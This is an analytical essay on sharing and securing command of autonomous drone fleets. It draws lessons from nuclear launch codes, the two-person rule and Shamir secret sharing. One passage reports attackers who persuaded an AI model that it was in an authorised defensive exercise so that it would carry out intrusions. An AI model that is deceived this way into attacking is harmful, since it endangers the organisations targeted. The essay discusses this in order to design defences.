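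Capturing one weapon can also help an enemy take control of the whole fleet. Engineers who have a captured drone can search its software for as long as they like, and what they find may work against every other drone of that model. An army that sends drones into battle should therefore assume that its enemies have examined some of them, and should ensure that no secret stored in one drone gives access to the others.

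An army could make its fleet harder to steal by running different software on different parts of it, but several versions are harder to maintain than one. Suppose a fifth of the fleet is enough to be decisive, and a thief has a 1% chance each year of finding a usable flaw in any given version. If every drone runs the same version, he has a 1% chance of taking the whole fleet. If ten unrelated versions each run on a tenth of the drones, he needs flaws in two of them, and his chance of taking a decisive share falls to 0.43%. But if dividing the engineers among ten versions doubles his chance against each one to 2%, his chance of taking a decisive share is 1.6%, and the country would be safer with one well-maintained version.

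The Pentagon wants to standardize its networks. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who directs the agency that runs them, says the military won't be able to move fast enough without a standard architecture, according to *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era* (Harper, 2026). He was talking about networks, but the same reasoning applies to drone software, because engineers can repair a uniform fleet quickly.

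Sending updates in stages may be a better compromise than writing ten versions. If fifty drones receive each update a week before the others, engineers have a chance to notice a malicious update before it reaches the rest. But urgent repairs also reach the other drones a week late.

### What AI changes

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that advanced AI would transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). ASD's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), the Australian agency's summary, adds that AI is shortening the time between a flaw's discovery and its use in an attack. CyberScoop reported that the agencies expected advanced hacking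 abilities to become widely available within the year, though they didn't specifically cite secret evidence for this.

In September, Stanton said that the number of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that defenders don't know about until someone exploits them, had grown tenfold. Attackers can also use AI to combine several flaws that each look insignificant. In *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'* (Lawrence, 2026), Stanton says the Pentagon has put off maintaining its networks for three decades.

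AI systems have already carried out real intrusions. In a 2026 commentary for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Burak Oktenli describes a campaign that an AI company disclosed in November 2025. State-linked attackers used an AI model against about thirty organisations, and people intervened at only a handful of points.

These warnings concern computer networks, and none describes the theft of an autonomous weapon. A drone that rarely connects to anything may be harder to reach than an office computer. If AI makes credentials easier to steal, a government can compensate by requiring more approvals, but more approvals won't protect it from a flaw in the drones' software. Under a three-of-five rule, if the chance of a flaw that exposes everything rises from 0.5% a year to 5%, the total risk of theft rises about tenfold. Stanton's figure doesn't mean this has happened, because defenders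 can use AI to find the same flaws first.

The US armed forces are trying to secure their networks and weapons. The army's cyber command has planned an entire network protection team of AI agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026). By December the Pentagon was also working to secure weapons and older hardware, according to *Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems, operational technology* (Bernstein, 2026). However, Stanton warned against relying too much on agents. If one changed a network setting that its operators didn't understand, it could cut off an infantryman's radio in the middle of a firefight. A hasty defence against theft can therefore leave forces unable to act.

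Finding a flaw is of little use if the fix takes months to reach the weapons. The Record's *Pentagon grapples with securing AI as it moves toward autonomous warfare* reports that the Pentagon increasingly depends on commercial software not originally designed for military use, and that contracts written for fixed hardware can slow the delivery of new technology. In the article, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, says the government has to "write better contracts".

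Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants the planned Autonomous Warfare Command to combine buying weapons with using them, so that engineers and troops can adapt quickly, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). This could make updates more frequent, which would fix flaws sooner but also give anyone who had infiltrated a supplier more opportunities to tamper with the weapons.

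If a weapon uses AI to interpret its orders, an attacker may also be able to deceive the AI without changing any software. In the 2025 intrusion, the attackers persuaded the model that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise. Oktenli therefore proposes that a separate mechanism, preferably anchored in hardware that the AI can't control, decide whether the weapon has permission to attack. If permission didn't arrive within a set time, the weapon would abort.

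Such a mechanism could also stop a malicious update, if updates couldn't alter it. The army would still have to trust whoever made the hardware, and an enemy who could block the permission signal could keep the whole fleet from attacking.

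## What nuclear control codes do and do not prevent

Since the early 1960s, nuclear states have built weapons that don't work without permission, and they have worried about what happens if the permission never arrives. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this problem the *always/never dilemma*. As War on the Rocks describes it, nuclear weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders them to, but never without a legal order. An arsenal that might not launch could tempt an enemy into a surprise attack, and an unauthorized launch could start a war that no government chose. A blog post, *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, quotes Scott Sagan's view that American commanders "have been asked to do the impossible".

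Safeguards against unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon often make authorized use harder. If a bomb needs a code, a thief without the code can't set it off, but neither can the bomb's crew if the first attack kills everyone who knows it. The air force could give every crew the code in advance, but then a thief could get it by robbing or persuading a single crew. Physical custody involves the same trade-off. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a report on American launch authority, describes how President Harry Truman kept atomic bombs in civilian hands in the late 1940s so that no "dashing lieutenant colonel" could decide to drop one. Civilian custody made it hard for officers to misuse the bombs, but it also kept them from using the bombs quickly in a war.

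The "never" requirement covers theft, and the "always" requirement covers failure to act. Neither covers a seizure of power or a reckless war, because in those cases the person the weapons are built to obey gives the order.

### Codes that unlock and codes that identify

There is more than one kind of nuclear code. An *unlocking code* opens a *permissive action link*, a device in or on a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming or launching it without the right code. The earliest links were little more than combination locks. Some versions split the number between two people so that neither knew all of it.

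Later locks had longer codes and limited the number of guesses. A thief who tries one combination every five seconds can get through all 10,000 combinations of a four-digit code within 14 hours. If the weapon shuts down after five wrong guesses, his chance of finding the code is 1 in 2,000. Designers also buried the locks deep inside the weapon to make them very hard to bypass.

These locks can let one party hold a weapon while another controls its use. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had the third-largest nuclear arsenal in the world on its territory, but Moscow kept the codes. Ukraine's engineers might eventually have replaced the locks, but its government agreed in 1994 to give the weapons up.

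An *authentication code* shows that an order is genuine but doesn't unlock the weapon. The American president has a card, known as the "biscuit", with a code that proves who he is. Launch crews keep cards called sealed authenticators in a safe and compare them with the codes in any order they receive. These codes protect against someone impersonating the president, but preventing a thief from using a stolen warhead requires a lock on the warhead itself.

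The biscuit has sometimes gone missing. Knight-Boyle recounts that after a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the card in them, and the FBI retrieved it from the rubbish. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his for months. Someone who found the card could not have launched a weapon with it alone. The bigger danger was probably that a president without it would be slow to prove his identity in an emergency, which would delay an authorized launch.

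### From the president to the missiles

The details of an American launch order are secret, but public accounts agree on most of the steps. The president can begin the process at any time through the military aide who follows him with the "football", a briefcase of war plans. He would normally consult advisers first, including the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. He doesn't need their agreement, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024), neither the military nor Congress can overrule him.

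Once the president has chosen an option, staff in the Pentagon's war room ask him to confirm his identity with the code on his card, which takes a few seconds. They then write a launch message of about 150 characters, which contains the chosen plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons. The president never has the unlock codes. The war room and a few alternate command centres hold them, and the most senior officer on duty there is normally a colonel (Blair, 2018, *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*).

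The message goes straight to the crews, who check it against their sealed authenticators. Everyone below the president works under the *two-person rule*, which forbids anyone from accessing or controlling the weapons alone.

| Step | What the check establishes | People who must act |
|---|---|---|
| The president chooses an option | Nothing | 1 |
| The president gives the code on his card | The caller is the president | 1 |
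| The war room sends the message | The president's code matches | At least 2 |
| Crews launch missiles from silos | The message came from a command centre | 4, in two crews |
| A submarine crew launches its missiles | The message came from a command centre | Reportedly 4 |

Five two-officer silo crews control each squadron of 50 missiles. A crew votes to launch when both officers turn their keys at the same moment, and two crews' votes are enough to launch the missiles. Knight-Boyle points out that the missiles would therefore launch even if six of the ten officers refused, provided those six made up three whole crews. Four officers could block the launch if each belonged to a different crew, unless an airborne command post, which can also launch the missiles, took over.

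This is joint approval with k = 2 and n = 5, except that each of the five keyholders is a pair who must agree. If each officer independently carries out a proper order 90% of the time, a crew votes to launch 81% of the time, and at least two crews do so 99.4% of the time. If each officer independently has a 1% chance of joining an unauthorised launch, the chance that at least two crews would vote for it is about 1 in 10 million, and they would still need the unlocking codes. The voting system therefore does well on both "always" and "never". It would do much worse if a forged message deceived every crew at once.

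Missiles in silos could launch within five minutes of the president's order, and those on submarines after about 15. Nobody can recall them after launch. If an enemy attack were on its way, the president would probably have less than ten minutes to decide whether to launch. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, said the system is "designed for speed and decisiveness" and not for debating the decision.

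### How the locks came about

In late 1960, members of a congressional committee toured bases in Europe where the United States had made nuclear weapons available to its allies. At one base in Germany, they saw allied fighter-bombers at the end of a runway, already carrying American nuclear bombs. An American sentry of about 18, armed with a carbine and eight rounds, was there to stop anyone from taking off without permission. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who was advising the group, asked him whether he would shoot at the pilot or the bomb, and the sentry did not know.

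Agnew and engineers at Sandia, another weapons laboratory, promoted electrical locks as a better solution. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons in Europe. The locks were mainly meant to protect against theft, by allies as well as enemies, but American generals were a worry too. General Horace Wade later said that his superior Thomas Power, who ran Strategic Air Command, could have launched the force under certain conditions, "and he knew it".

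The armed services resisted the locks for years. They feared that a faulty lock or a missing code would disable the weapons in a war, and they didn't want to lose their independence. The locks did have one military advantage. They let the army spread its weapons over many sites in Europe without losing control of them, so that a single attack couldn't destroy or capture them all. In this way the locks helped with both of Feaver's aims.

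Kennedy's order didn't cover the long-range forces based in the United States. Blair dates the locks on bombers to 1970, on silo missiles to 1977 and on submarines to 1997. He had been a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Bruce Blair on a Nuclear Debate*. In 2004 he claimed that the Minuteman missiles already had a lock when he served, but that Strategic Air Command had set the code to eight zeros so that no crew would ever be without it. By his account, crews had to check that the dials still showed zeros as part of the launch checklist.

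The Air Force told a congressional committee in 2014 that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros "to enable" a Minuteman missile. That could be literally true even if the code was eight zeros, since nobody has ever launched one in war. The public case that the code was eight zeros rests largely on Blair's word, though his service as a launch officer makes him more credible. If he was right, for years the missiles had a lock that wouldn't have stopped anyone who could reach the dials. A government that wants to know whether its weapons are safe from theft therefore has to check how crews use the locks, as well as whether the weapons have them.

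The American navy was the last service to adopt launch codes because it is hard to send a code to a submerged submarine, especially after an attack has destroyed the transmitters. Until 1997, a submarine crew that had lost contact could technically have launched its missiles without a code from outside if enough of its officers cooperated. Now the crew needs a code from the launch order to open the safe that holds the captain's key.

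Britain never adopted such codes for its submarines. The BBC reported in 2007 that the Royal Navy had objected to the implication that its officers might disobey orders. It also reported that the air force had used a key like one for a bicycle lock to arm its nuclear bombs until it retired them in 1998. A British submarine crew can launch its Trident missiles without a code from London, although several people must take part. Each new prime minister writes a letter to the submarine commanders, who would open it only if an attack had destroyed the government. The letter may tell them to retaliate, not to retaliate or to use their own judgement. This system helps ensure that Britain can retaliate even after losing its government, but it relies on the crew to prevent an unauthorised launch.

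### What the codes don't check

In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who had flown rescue missions in Vietnam, was training in California to launch Minuteman missiles. He asked how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course. It held that a launch officer didn't need to know the answer, and Hering replied that he did need to know, because he was a human being. A board recommended his discharge for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership, and he left the service in 1975 after losing his appeal.

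No code could have settled his question. The sealed authenticator lets a crew confirm that a message came from a command centre, and the biscuit lets the command centre confirm that the caller is the president. Neither shows whether the president is sane, or whether his order is legal or sensible. Knight-Boyle notes that officers in an underground bunker wouldn't know whether the United States was under attack.

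The people who could question an order are further up, at the command centre and Strategic Command. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that if the president called when there was no crisis, these officers should ask him what was happening and bring in his advisers. They would also have to refuse an illegal order. Kehler said he couldn't imagine them simply obeying.

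Blair was much less reassured. The war room normally sends the order directly to the crews, so the head of Strategic Command receives it when they do, and an order from him to stop would almost certainly arrive too late. Blair also thought that officers trained throughout their careers to obey civilians would probably defer to the president's judgement of what was legal. Kehler's account is more convincing for an order that comes without warning, because every officer involved would be suspicious and nobody would be in a hurry. But an unwise order is more likely during a war, when it would sound plausible. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon nuclear planner, told Knight-Boyle he doubted that a president would go mad one day and launch, but said there isn't much protection against one who is "erratic in a war".

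Officials have sometimes improvised a check on a president's power to order a nuclear strike. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told commanders to consult him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before carrying out a nuclear order from Richard Nixon, whose behaviour worried him. In January 2021 General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked officers in the nuclear chain to call him if they received such an order. Neither man had authority to stop a launch. Milley told Congress that he was in the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command.

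Codes also don't check the facts on which a president bases an order, so an order to retaliate after a false alarm would still have valid codes. In 1979 President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a call in the middle of the night telling him that 220 Soviet missiles were on their way. A second call raised the number to 2,200. He was about to wake Carter when a third call told him it was a false alarm, which Blair attributes to a faulty computer chip.

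Artificial intelligence could make errors of this kind harder to notice. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A leader could keep to that agreement and still decide on the basis of false information. Shanahan (2025), a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, welcomes the agreement in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* but worries more about AI in the intelligence and planning systems that shape what a leader believes. He warns that leaders may not know which of their information came from AI.

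### A second approver in Washington

Sole presidential authority began as a way to prevent nuclear attacks. Truman had not personally signed the order to bomb Hiroshima, which the secretary of war and the army's chief of staff approved. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, the army learned from a memo that a third bomb would soon be ready. General George Marshall wrote on the memo that nobody was to release the bomb over Japan without the president's express authority. In 1948 the National Security Council made the president's control a formal policy. Truman had been worried about overeager generals, though officials later justified the policy by the need to answer a Soviet attack within minutes.

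Dumbacher observes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that past reforms aimed to stop unauthorised launches, whereas current proposals aim to stop an unwise first strike by a president. In the best-known proposal, from 2017, Columbia University professors Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman suggested requiring two certifications for any first use of nuclear weapons. The defence secretary would certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Neither certification would be needed if the country was under attack.

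Congress has several bills on the subject. The Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act, from Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, would forbid a first strike without congressional approval. Representative Scott Peters' Nuclear First-Strike Security Act would require only that the defence secretary certify an order as valid and legal, with an exception for warnings of an incoming attack. Peters admits that his bill trades some speed for restraint, but he argues in *Nuclear war shouldn't come down to just one person* (Peters, 2026) that the burden is light because the defence secretary "will almost certainly be reachable during a crisis".

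Blair's article gives some reason to doubt this. He reports that in the decade before 2018, key advisers often failed to join the president's call in time during nuclear exercises and real missile alerts, and sometimes none of them joined. But those cases involved emergencies lasting minutes, which Peters' exception would cover, and a president planning a first strike can usually wait an hour to reach one official. Congress could also let any one of several named officials act as the second approver.

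Concern about delay is a stronger objection to the exception than to the rule, because people may disagree about when the exception applies. If a president receives intelligence that North Korea is fuelling a missile, the president might call a strike on the missile a response to an attack, while a lawyer might call it a first use. Knight-Boyle expects such disputes to delay orders and confuse officers about whom to obey.

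Opponents also fear that a second approver would weaken deterrence, because an enemy might gamble on the two approvers disagreeing and allies that rely on American protection might trust it less. *The Danger of Tampering with America's Nuclear Command and Control System* (2017), a reply to Betts and Waxman, stresses that the present system has helped to deter nuclear war for more than seventy years. The objection seems fairly weak when the United States has already suffered a nuclear attack, because the certificates wouldn't apply. It seems stronger when an ally faces a conventional invasion, which the United States has long reserved the right to answer with nuclear weapons.

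The constitutional objection is probably the most serious in practice. The president is commander-in-chief, and Knight-Boyle thinks that giving an unelected official a veto over him would be constitutionally and democratically problematic. The Federation of American Scientists' *President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons, & More from CRS* calls it an "unresolved question" whether Congress may limit the launch power at all. Blair suggests that Congress could avoid this problem by withholding money for new nuclear weapons until the executive branch itself adds more people to the launch process. A later president could reverse that change.

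Even if requiring a second approver were constitutional, the defence secretary and the attorney general might rarely refuse the president, who appoints them and can dismiss them. Their approval would be more useful against theft. Blair points out that certification by the defence secretary would make it harder for hackers to launch weapons by imitating the president, and even a completely loyal secretary could confirm that the president had given the order.

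The dispute has sharpened under President Donald Trump, particularly since the war with Iran began in 2026. *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (Slovic and McDermott, 2026) argues that he has many of the psychological traits that could lead to an unjustifiable nuclear attack. *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein, 2026) reports that the Pentagon official Elbridge Colby disclosed in September that the department was "increasing" the nuclear options available to the president. In a poll that Knight-Boyle cites, 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with sole authority, but the bills have few sponsors, and Dumbacher thinks they are unlikely to pass.

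### When nobody can reach the president

If only one person can order a launch, an enemy may hope to prevent retaliation by killing that person first. Strategists call this *decapitation*. President Dwight Eisenhower addressed the risk by authorising some uses of nuclear weapons in advance. In 1956 he allowed air defence forces to use them against bombers attacking American territory. By 1959 he had authorised certain senior commanders to respond with nuclear weapons to a major attack if they had no time to contact him or couldn't get through.

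This turned sole authority into something close to a single-approval rule in an emergency. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, warned him in January 1961 that a commander facing a substantial Russian attack could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative" if he failed to reach the president. From 1957 until 1968, standing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, even if China had done nothing.

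In 1968 President Lyndon Johnson revised those orders after the advisers at the meeting unanimously recommended it. Later presidents gradually withdrew the remaining authority, and the last known delegation ended in 1992. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Better warning systems, submarines that could survive a first strike and airborne command posts had also made advance delegation less necessary. Arceneaux argues that states that let lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis make the crisis more dangerous.

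Other proposals would give the president more time. Winnefeld (2019), a retired admiral, recommends a delayed response. In a version that Dumbacher describes, the president would order a retaliatory launch for a later hour while the enemy missiles were still in the air. He could cancel the order if the warning turned out to be false, and the order would stand if he was killed. Dumbacher expects the military to reject the idea because it might make retaliation look less certain to enemies and allies.

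The Soviet Union built a system for the same purpose called Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand. It entered service in 1985. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on it, later explained it to Western researchers. In a crisis, the leadership could switch the system on. Sensors would look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and the system would check whether it still had contact with the General Staff. If it detected explosions and could not make contact, authority would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the nuclear missiles below.

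Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter, but by most accounts the leadership rejected it. Yarynich thought Perimeter made war less likely because a leader who saw a doubtful warning didn't have to launch at once. He could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died. The argument is good, but the Soviet Union kept the system secret, so it could hardly have deterred the Americans. Perimeter also depended on its sensors and on a handful of officers whom nobody outside the bunker could correct. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was still in operation.

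### Moscow and Beijing

Russia's published nuclear doctrine leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a briefcase that connects them to the command system. Accounts differ on whether the president can order a launch alone or needs at least one of the others to confirm it. According to most Western accounts, the General Staff can send a launch order to the crews or fire many of the land-based missiles directly by remote control. If so, the crews of those missiles might not be able to prevent a launch by refusing the order.

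The Moscow coup of August 1991 showed why it matters whether a nuclear launch requires the president's approval. The plotters cut Gorbachev's communications in Crimea, which disabled his nuclear briefcase. Yazov, the defence minister and one of the plotters, had the second briefcase, and the chief of the General Staff had the third. If the system required Gorbachev's approval, the Soviet Union could not lawfully have answered a nuclear attack for about three days. Otherwise, one of the plotters shared control of the largest nuclear arsenal in the world. The heads of the missile forces, the navy and the air force reportedly agreed among themselves not to carry out nuclear orders from the plotters.

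China has long relied on physical separation instead of codes. For decades it stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles, under separate units, so a rogue missile brigade would have had no warheads to fire. It could do this because it promised never to use nuclear weapons first and planned to retaliate only after an attack, perhaps days later. It is unclear from public information whether its weapons also have electronic locks. Chinese officials asked the United States for help with such locks in the early 1990s, but the Clinton administration refused, for fear of revealing too much about American designs.

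China's arsenal is growing and becoming quicker to launch. Dumbacher expects it to reach about 1,000 weapons by 2030, and the Pentagon reported in late 2025 that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silos. If those missiles carry warheads in peacetime, China can respond faster but has less protection against rogue units.

The Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, has the authority to use China's nuclear weapons. It had seven members in 2022. By the end of January 2026, after a series of expulsions and investigations, only Xi and one other member were still in good standing. Outsiders don't know whether a launch requires a vote of the commission. If it does, Xi would have needed to persuade only one colleague at that point.

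## Ways to share command of an autonomous fleet

A rule that several people must approve an order protects a country only if something enforces it. Some Chinese officers believed in 1989 that the order to enter Beijing needed Zhao Ziyang's signature, but the tanks set out without it. Engineers can build a drone that checks the signatures itself and won't take off if one is missing.

Torges divides nuclear states' safeguards into three types, which he thinks armies could adapt for AI. *Integrity of command* ensures that the force acts only on genuine orders. *Containment* limits how much of the force any one compromised person or machine can reach, and avoids flaws that all the weapons share. *Soundness of command* checks the order itself, either by requiring more than one party to commit the force or by letting people or machines further down the chain of command refuse an order on narrow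 grounds such as illegality.

He expects commanders to welcome integrity of command and containment, because these protect their own control against hackers and malfunctioning AI. They often resist soundness of command because it constrains them, and usually nobody can introduce it without their consent. This seems broadly right, though he may be too optimistic about containment. A general will gladly let engineers divide a network so that a virus can't spread through it, but containment also includes dividing the right to give orders among 200 officers, which takes power away from the general.

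Leaders may be easier to persuade to share command while none of them knows who will control the fleet. Davidson and colleagues argue that even powerful people have an interest in preventing coups if they can't tell who will be in a position to attempt one. A government that expects to lose an election someday has a good reason to accept rules that will restrict its successors, even if they also restrict it now.

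### Splitting a key

The simplest way to require joint approval is to store a list of keyholders in every drone, which carries out an order only if it has enough valid signatures. But when a minister who holds a key resigns, engineers have to change the list on every drone. The alternative is to give the whole fleet a single key and split it among the keyholders.

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a puzzle about eleven scientists who want any six of them, but no fewer, to be able to open a cabinet. With ordinary padlocks, they need 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. They need 462 because eleven people can form that many groups of five, and each group needs its own lock that none of its members can open.

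Shamir's own method uses simple algebra. Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three keyholders should be able to recover it. Someone picks a straight line that has the value 7 at x = 0, such as 7 + 3x, where the 3 is chosen at random. The arithmetic is modulo 11, which means that numbers start again from 0 after 10, as the hours on a clock start again after 12. The keyholders receive these shares:

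- The defence minister gets the value at x = 1, which is 7 + 3 = 10.
- The chief of staff gets the value at x = 2, which is 7 + 6 = 13, or 2 modulo 11.
- The speaker of parliament gets the value at x = 3, which is 7 + 9 = 16, or 5 modulo 11.

The minister and the speaker now want to recover the key. Between x = 1 and x = 3, the line goes from 10 to 5, a change of −5, which is the same as 6 modulo 11. The line changes by 6 over two steps, so each step adds 3. The key is one step back from the minister's share, at x = 0, so it is 10 − 3 = 7.

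The minister can't work this out alone. If the key were 4, a line that rises by 6 at each step would pass through her share, and if the key were 9, a line that rises by 1 would. Each of the eleven possible keys fits exactly one line through her share, so she learns nothing from it about which key is right. Real keys have nearly 80 digits, and a three-of-five rule uses a curve that takes three points to determine, but the principle is the same. With three of five, the country can still recover the key after losing any two shares, and a thief who steals two learns nothing about it.

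The keyholders can also renew their shares without changing the key. If the new line is 7 + 5x, the shares become 1, 6 and 0. If a thief stole the minister's old share, 10, last year and steals the chief of staff's new share, 6, today, the line through those two points gives the wrong key, 3. As long as the keyholders destroy their old shares, a thief therefore has to steal enough shares between one renewal and the next.

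The method also allows some people to hold more shares than others. Shamir describes a company that needs three shares to sign a cheque and gives one to each executive, two to each vice-president and three to the president, who can then sign alone. If a government shared command of a fleet this way, the head of government could command it alone under a rule that looked like joint approval. A parliament checking for joint approval should therefore ask how many shares each person holds.

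### Signing without putting the key together

In the cheque example, a machine combines the shares, signs the cheque and then destroys its copy of the key. For a fleet of drones, that machine would be the best target for an attacker, because anyone who copied the key before the machine destroyed it could sign every later order alone.

A *threshold signature* avoids this. Each keyholder uses her share to produce part of a signature, and the parts combine into a whole signature without anyone assembling the key. Suppose the shares are the same as before, a computer converts an order into the number 4, and a valid signature is the key multiplied by the order, which is 7 × 4 = 28, or 6 modulo 11. The minister multiplies her share by the order and gets 10 × 4 = 40, or 7 modulo 11. The chief of staff gets 2 × 4 = 8. Since x = 1 lies halfway between 0 and 2, they can find the value at 0 by doubling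 the minister's number and subtracting his. This gives 14 − 8 = 6, the correct signature, and neither of them has seen the key or the other's share.

This version would be useless because anyone could divide the numbers by 4 and recover the shares. Real schemes use operations that are easy to carry out but, as far as is publicly known, impractical to reverse. The keyholders can also create their shares together, so that no one ever knows the key.

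Each drone stores only the public information it needs to check a signature. An enemy who captures a drone can learn how it checks orders but not how to forge them. But a threshold signature doesn't protect against an altered screen like the one that deceived Bybit's employees, or against a software update that removes the check.

A threshold signature also usually looks the same whichever keyholders took part, whereas a list of separate signatures shows who approved the order. A country that uses threshold signatures therefore needs another record of who signed.

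### Orders and authority that expire

A signature doesn't expire on its own, so a thief who recorded Monday's order to attack vehicles on the northern road could resend it on Friday, when refugees were using the road. Engineers can prevent this by giving each order an expiry time and a serial number that a drone accepts only once. The signature should also cover the limits of the mission, including the area, the hours, the type of target and the drones that may take part. If anyone changes one of these, the signature no longer matches.

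Authority can also expire. Each officer might hold a certificate that the keyholders must re-sign every week. If they dismiss him, his certificate lapses within days, even on a drone that receives no notice of the dismissal. A list of cancelled certificates works faster, but it can't reach a drone whose radio an enemy is jamming. The drone also needs its own clock, because an enemy can fake the satellite signals that many machines use to tell the time.

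Short-lived certificates limit what a thief can do with them, but they make it more likely that a break in communications will ground the fleet. They also give power to whoever renews them. The US Constitution uses a similar device for armies, which Congress may not fund for more than two years at a time. If a fleet's certificates lapsed every month unless parliament renewed them, a ruler who dissolved parliament would have a useless fleet within a month. That might weaken a dictatorship, but it wouldn't prevent a coup that was completed before the certificates lapsed.

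### Separate officers or joint approvers

Signatures and certificates can verify that an order came from authorized people, but someone still has to decide whom to authorize. Davidson and colleagues suggest two designs meant to ensure that no one person controls enough weapons for a coup. One keeps the existing military hierarchy and puts small groups of weapons under separate officers, so that a general can use a large force only through his subordinates. The other lets a large group of weapons act together, but only on orders that several people have approved. Larger changes to the weapons' objectives could require more approvers, and a court could be allowed to veto unlawful orders.

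Suppose the imaginary country's fleet has grown to 10,000 drones. With separate officers, a form of divided command, 200 officers command 50 drones each. With joint approvers, any three of five keyholders can send the whole fleet into action. The keyholders are the prime minister, the defence minister, the chief of staff, the speaker of parliament and the leader of the opposition.

### A sudden attack

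At four in the morning, enemy aircraft and armoured columns cross the northern border. The aircraft will reach the country's bases in ten minutes. Sixty officers command the 3,000 drones stationed nearby.

If each officer may defend his sector without asking anyone, and nine in ten of them respond, 2,700 drones can take off within a few minutes, but they may not fight well together. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, explains in *Interview with a drone expert on the future of AI warfare* that command and control covers both how a military organises its forces and how it coordinates their behaviour. Dividing command among separate officers keeps the familiar organisation but loses some coordination. A guest on a podcast hosted by Luisa Rodriguez argues that drones will change war most through coordination, since a swarm can attack from several directions at once and react to the enemy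 faster, and on a larger scale, than people can.

Suppose the enemy has 2,700 vehicles and aircraft, and each of the 54 groups picks 50 of them at random. The groups would leave about 980 targets unattacked and send two or more drones at many others. Software could divide the targets among the groups, while each officer still decided whether his own drones took off. But all the groups would then rely on the same list of targets, and an enemy who added a false one could mislead any of them.

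Waking and briefing three keyholders for joint approval could take half an hour. The best solution is to approve a limited mission in advance. *Humanity's Last Order* (Lacey, 2026) argues that advanced AI could make war too fast for human thought, and that a commander's intent, meaning what he wants the operation to achieve, would then be decisive. Deveraux also puts the important decisions before the launch. He thinks trained staff who have properly planned a lawful attack have already exercised the human judgement that the launch requires, as they do with other destructive munitions.

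The keyholders might therefore sign a standing order every Sunday that lets drones near the border attack military aircraft and armoured vehicles for the next seven days if they enter a strip 20 kilometres deep on the country's own side. The drones could then respond to an attack without waiting for a minister's approval. A false alarm could still kill the crew of an aircraft that had strayed across the border, but it couldn't send drones to the capital or to a foreign city. President Eisenhower's advance permission to use nuclear weapons carried a far greater risk, because one commander's mistake could have started a nuclear war.

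An enemy who learned the limits of the standing order would try to attack outside them, for example by firing rockets from his own side of the border or landing troops on the coast. The keyholders would then have to approve a new mission while under attack. They could widen the order to cover more surprises, but that would leave them with less control over the fleet.

The enemy might also kill the keyholders. For this reason, LawAI, a legal research organisation, describes the American president's sole authority over nuclear weapons as a potential single point of failure. A three-of-five rule still works if two keyholders die, but if a third dies, nobody can give the fleet a new mission, and the border drones can fight only until Sunday.

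Each keyholder therefore needs a deputy who can take over her share. But if a deputy takes over whenever a keyholder is silent, a plotter can silence her, as the men who held Gorbachev in Crimea did in 1991. It would be safer for each keyholder to choose her own deputy in advance, and for a judge to confirm that the keyholder is dead or unable to act before the deputy takes over. In wartime, confirmation might take hours, and the standing order would have to be enough until then.

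### An attempted theft

A foreign intelligence service now tries to steal the fleet. Dividing command among 200 officers contains the damage, because copying one officer's credentials gets the service only 50 drones, or 0.5% of the fleet. That is still enough for a massacre, and the service has many officers to target. Under joint approval it must compromise three keyholders, which is much harder, but if it succeeds it gets all 10,000 drones.

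The country could combine the designs. An officer alone could order only small missions within a standing order. For anything larger, each drone would require approval from three keyholders and from its own officer. A thief who had deceived three keyholders would still have to win over or deceive the officers one by one, gaining only 50 drones with each. Combining the designs would also raise the risk that drones fail to act, because a group would stay on the ground if its officer were asleep or out of contact.

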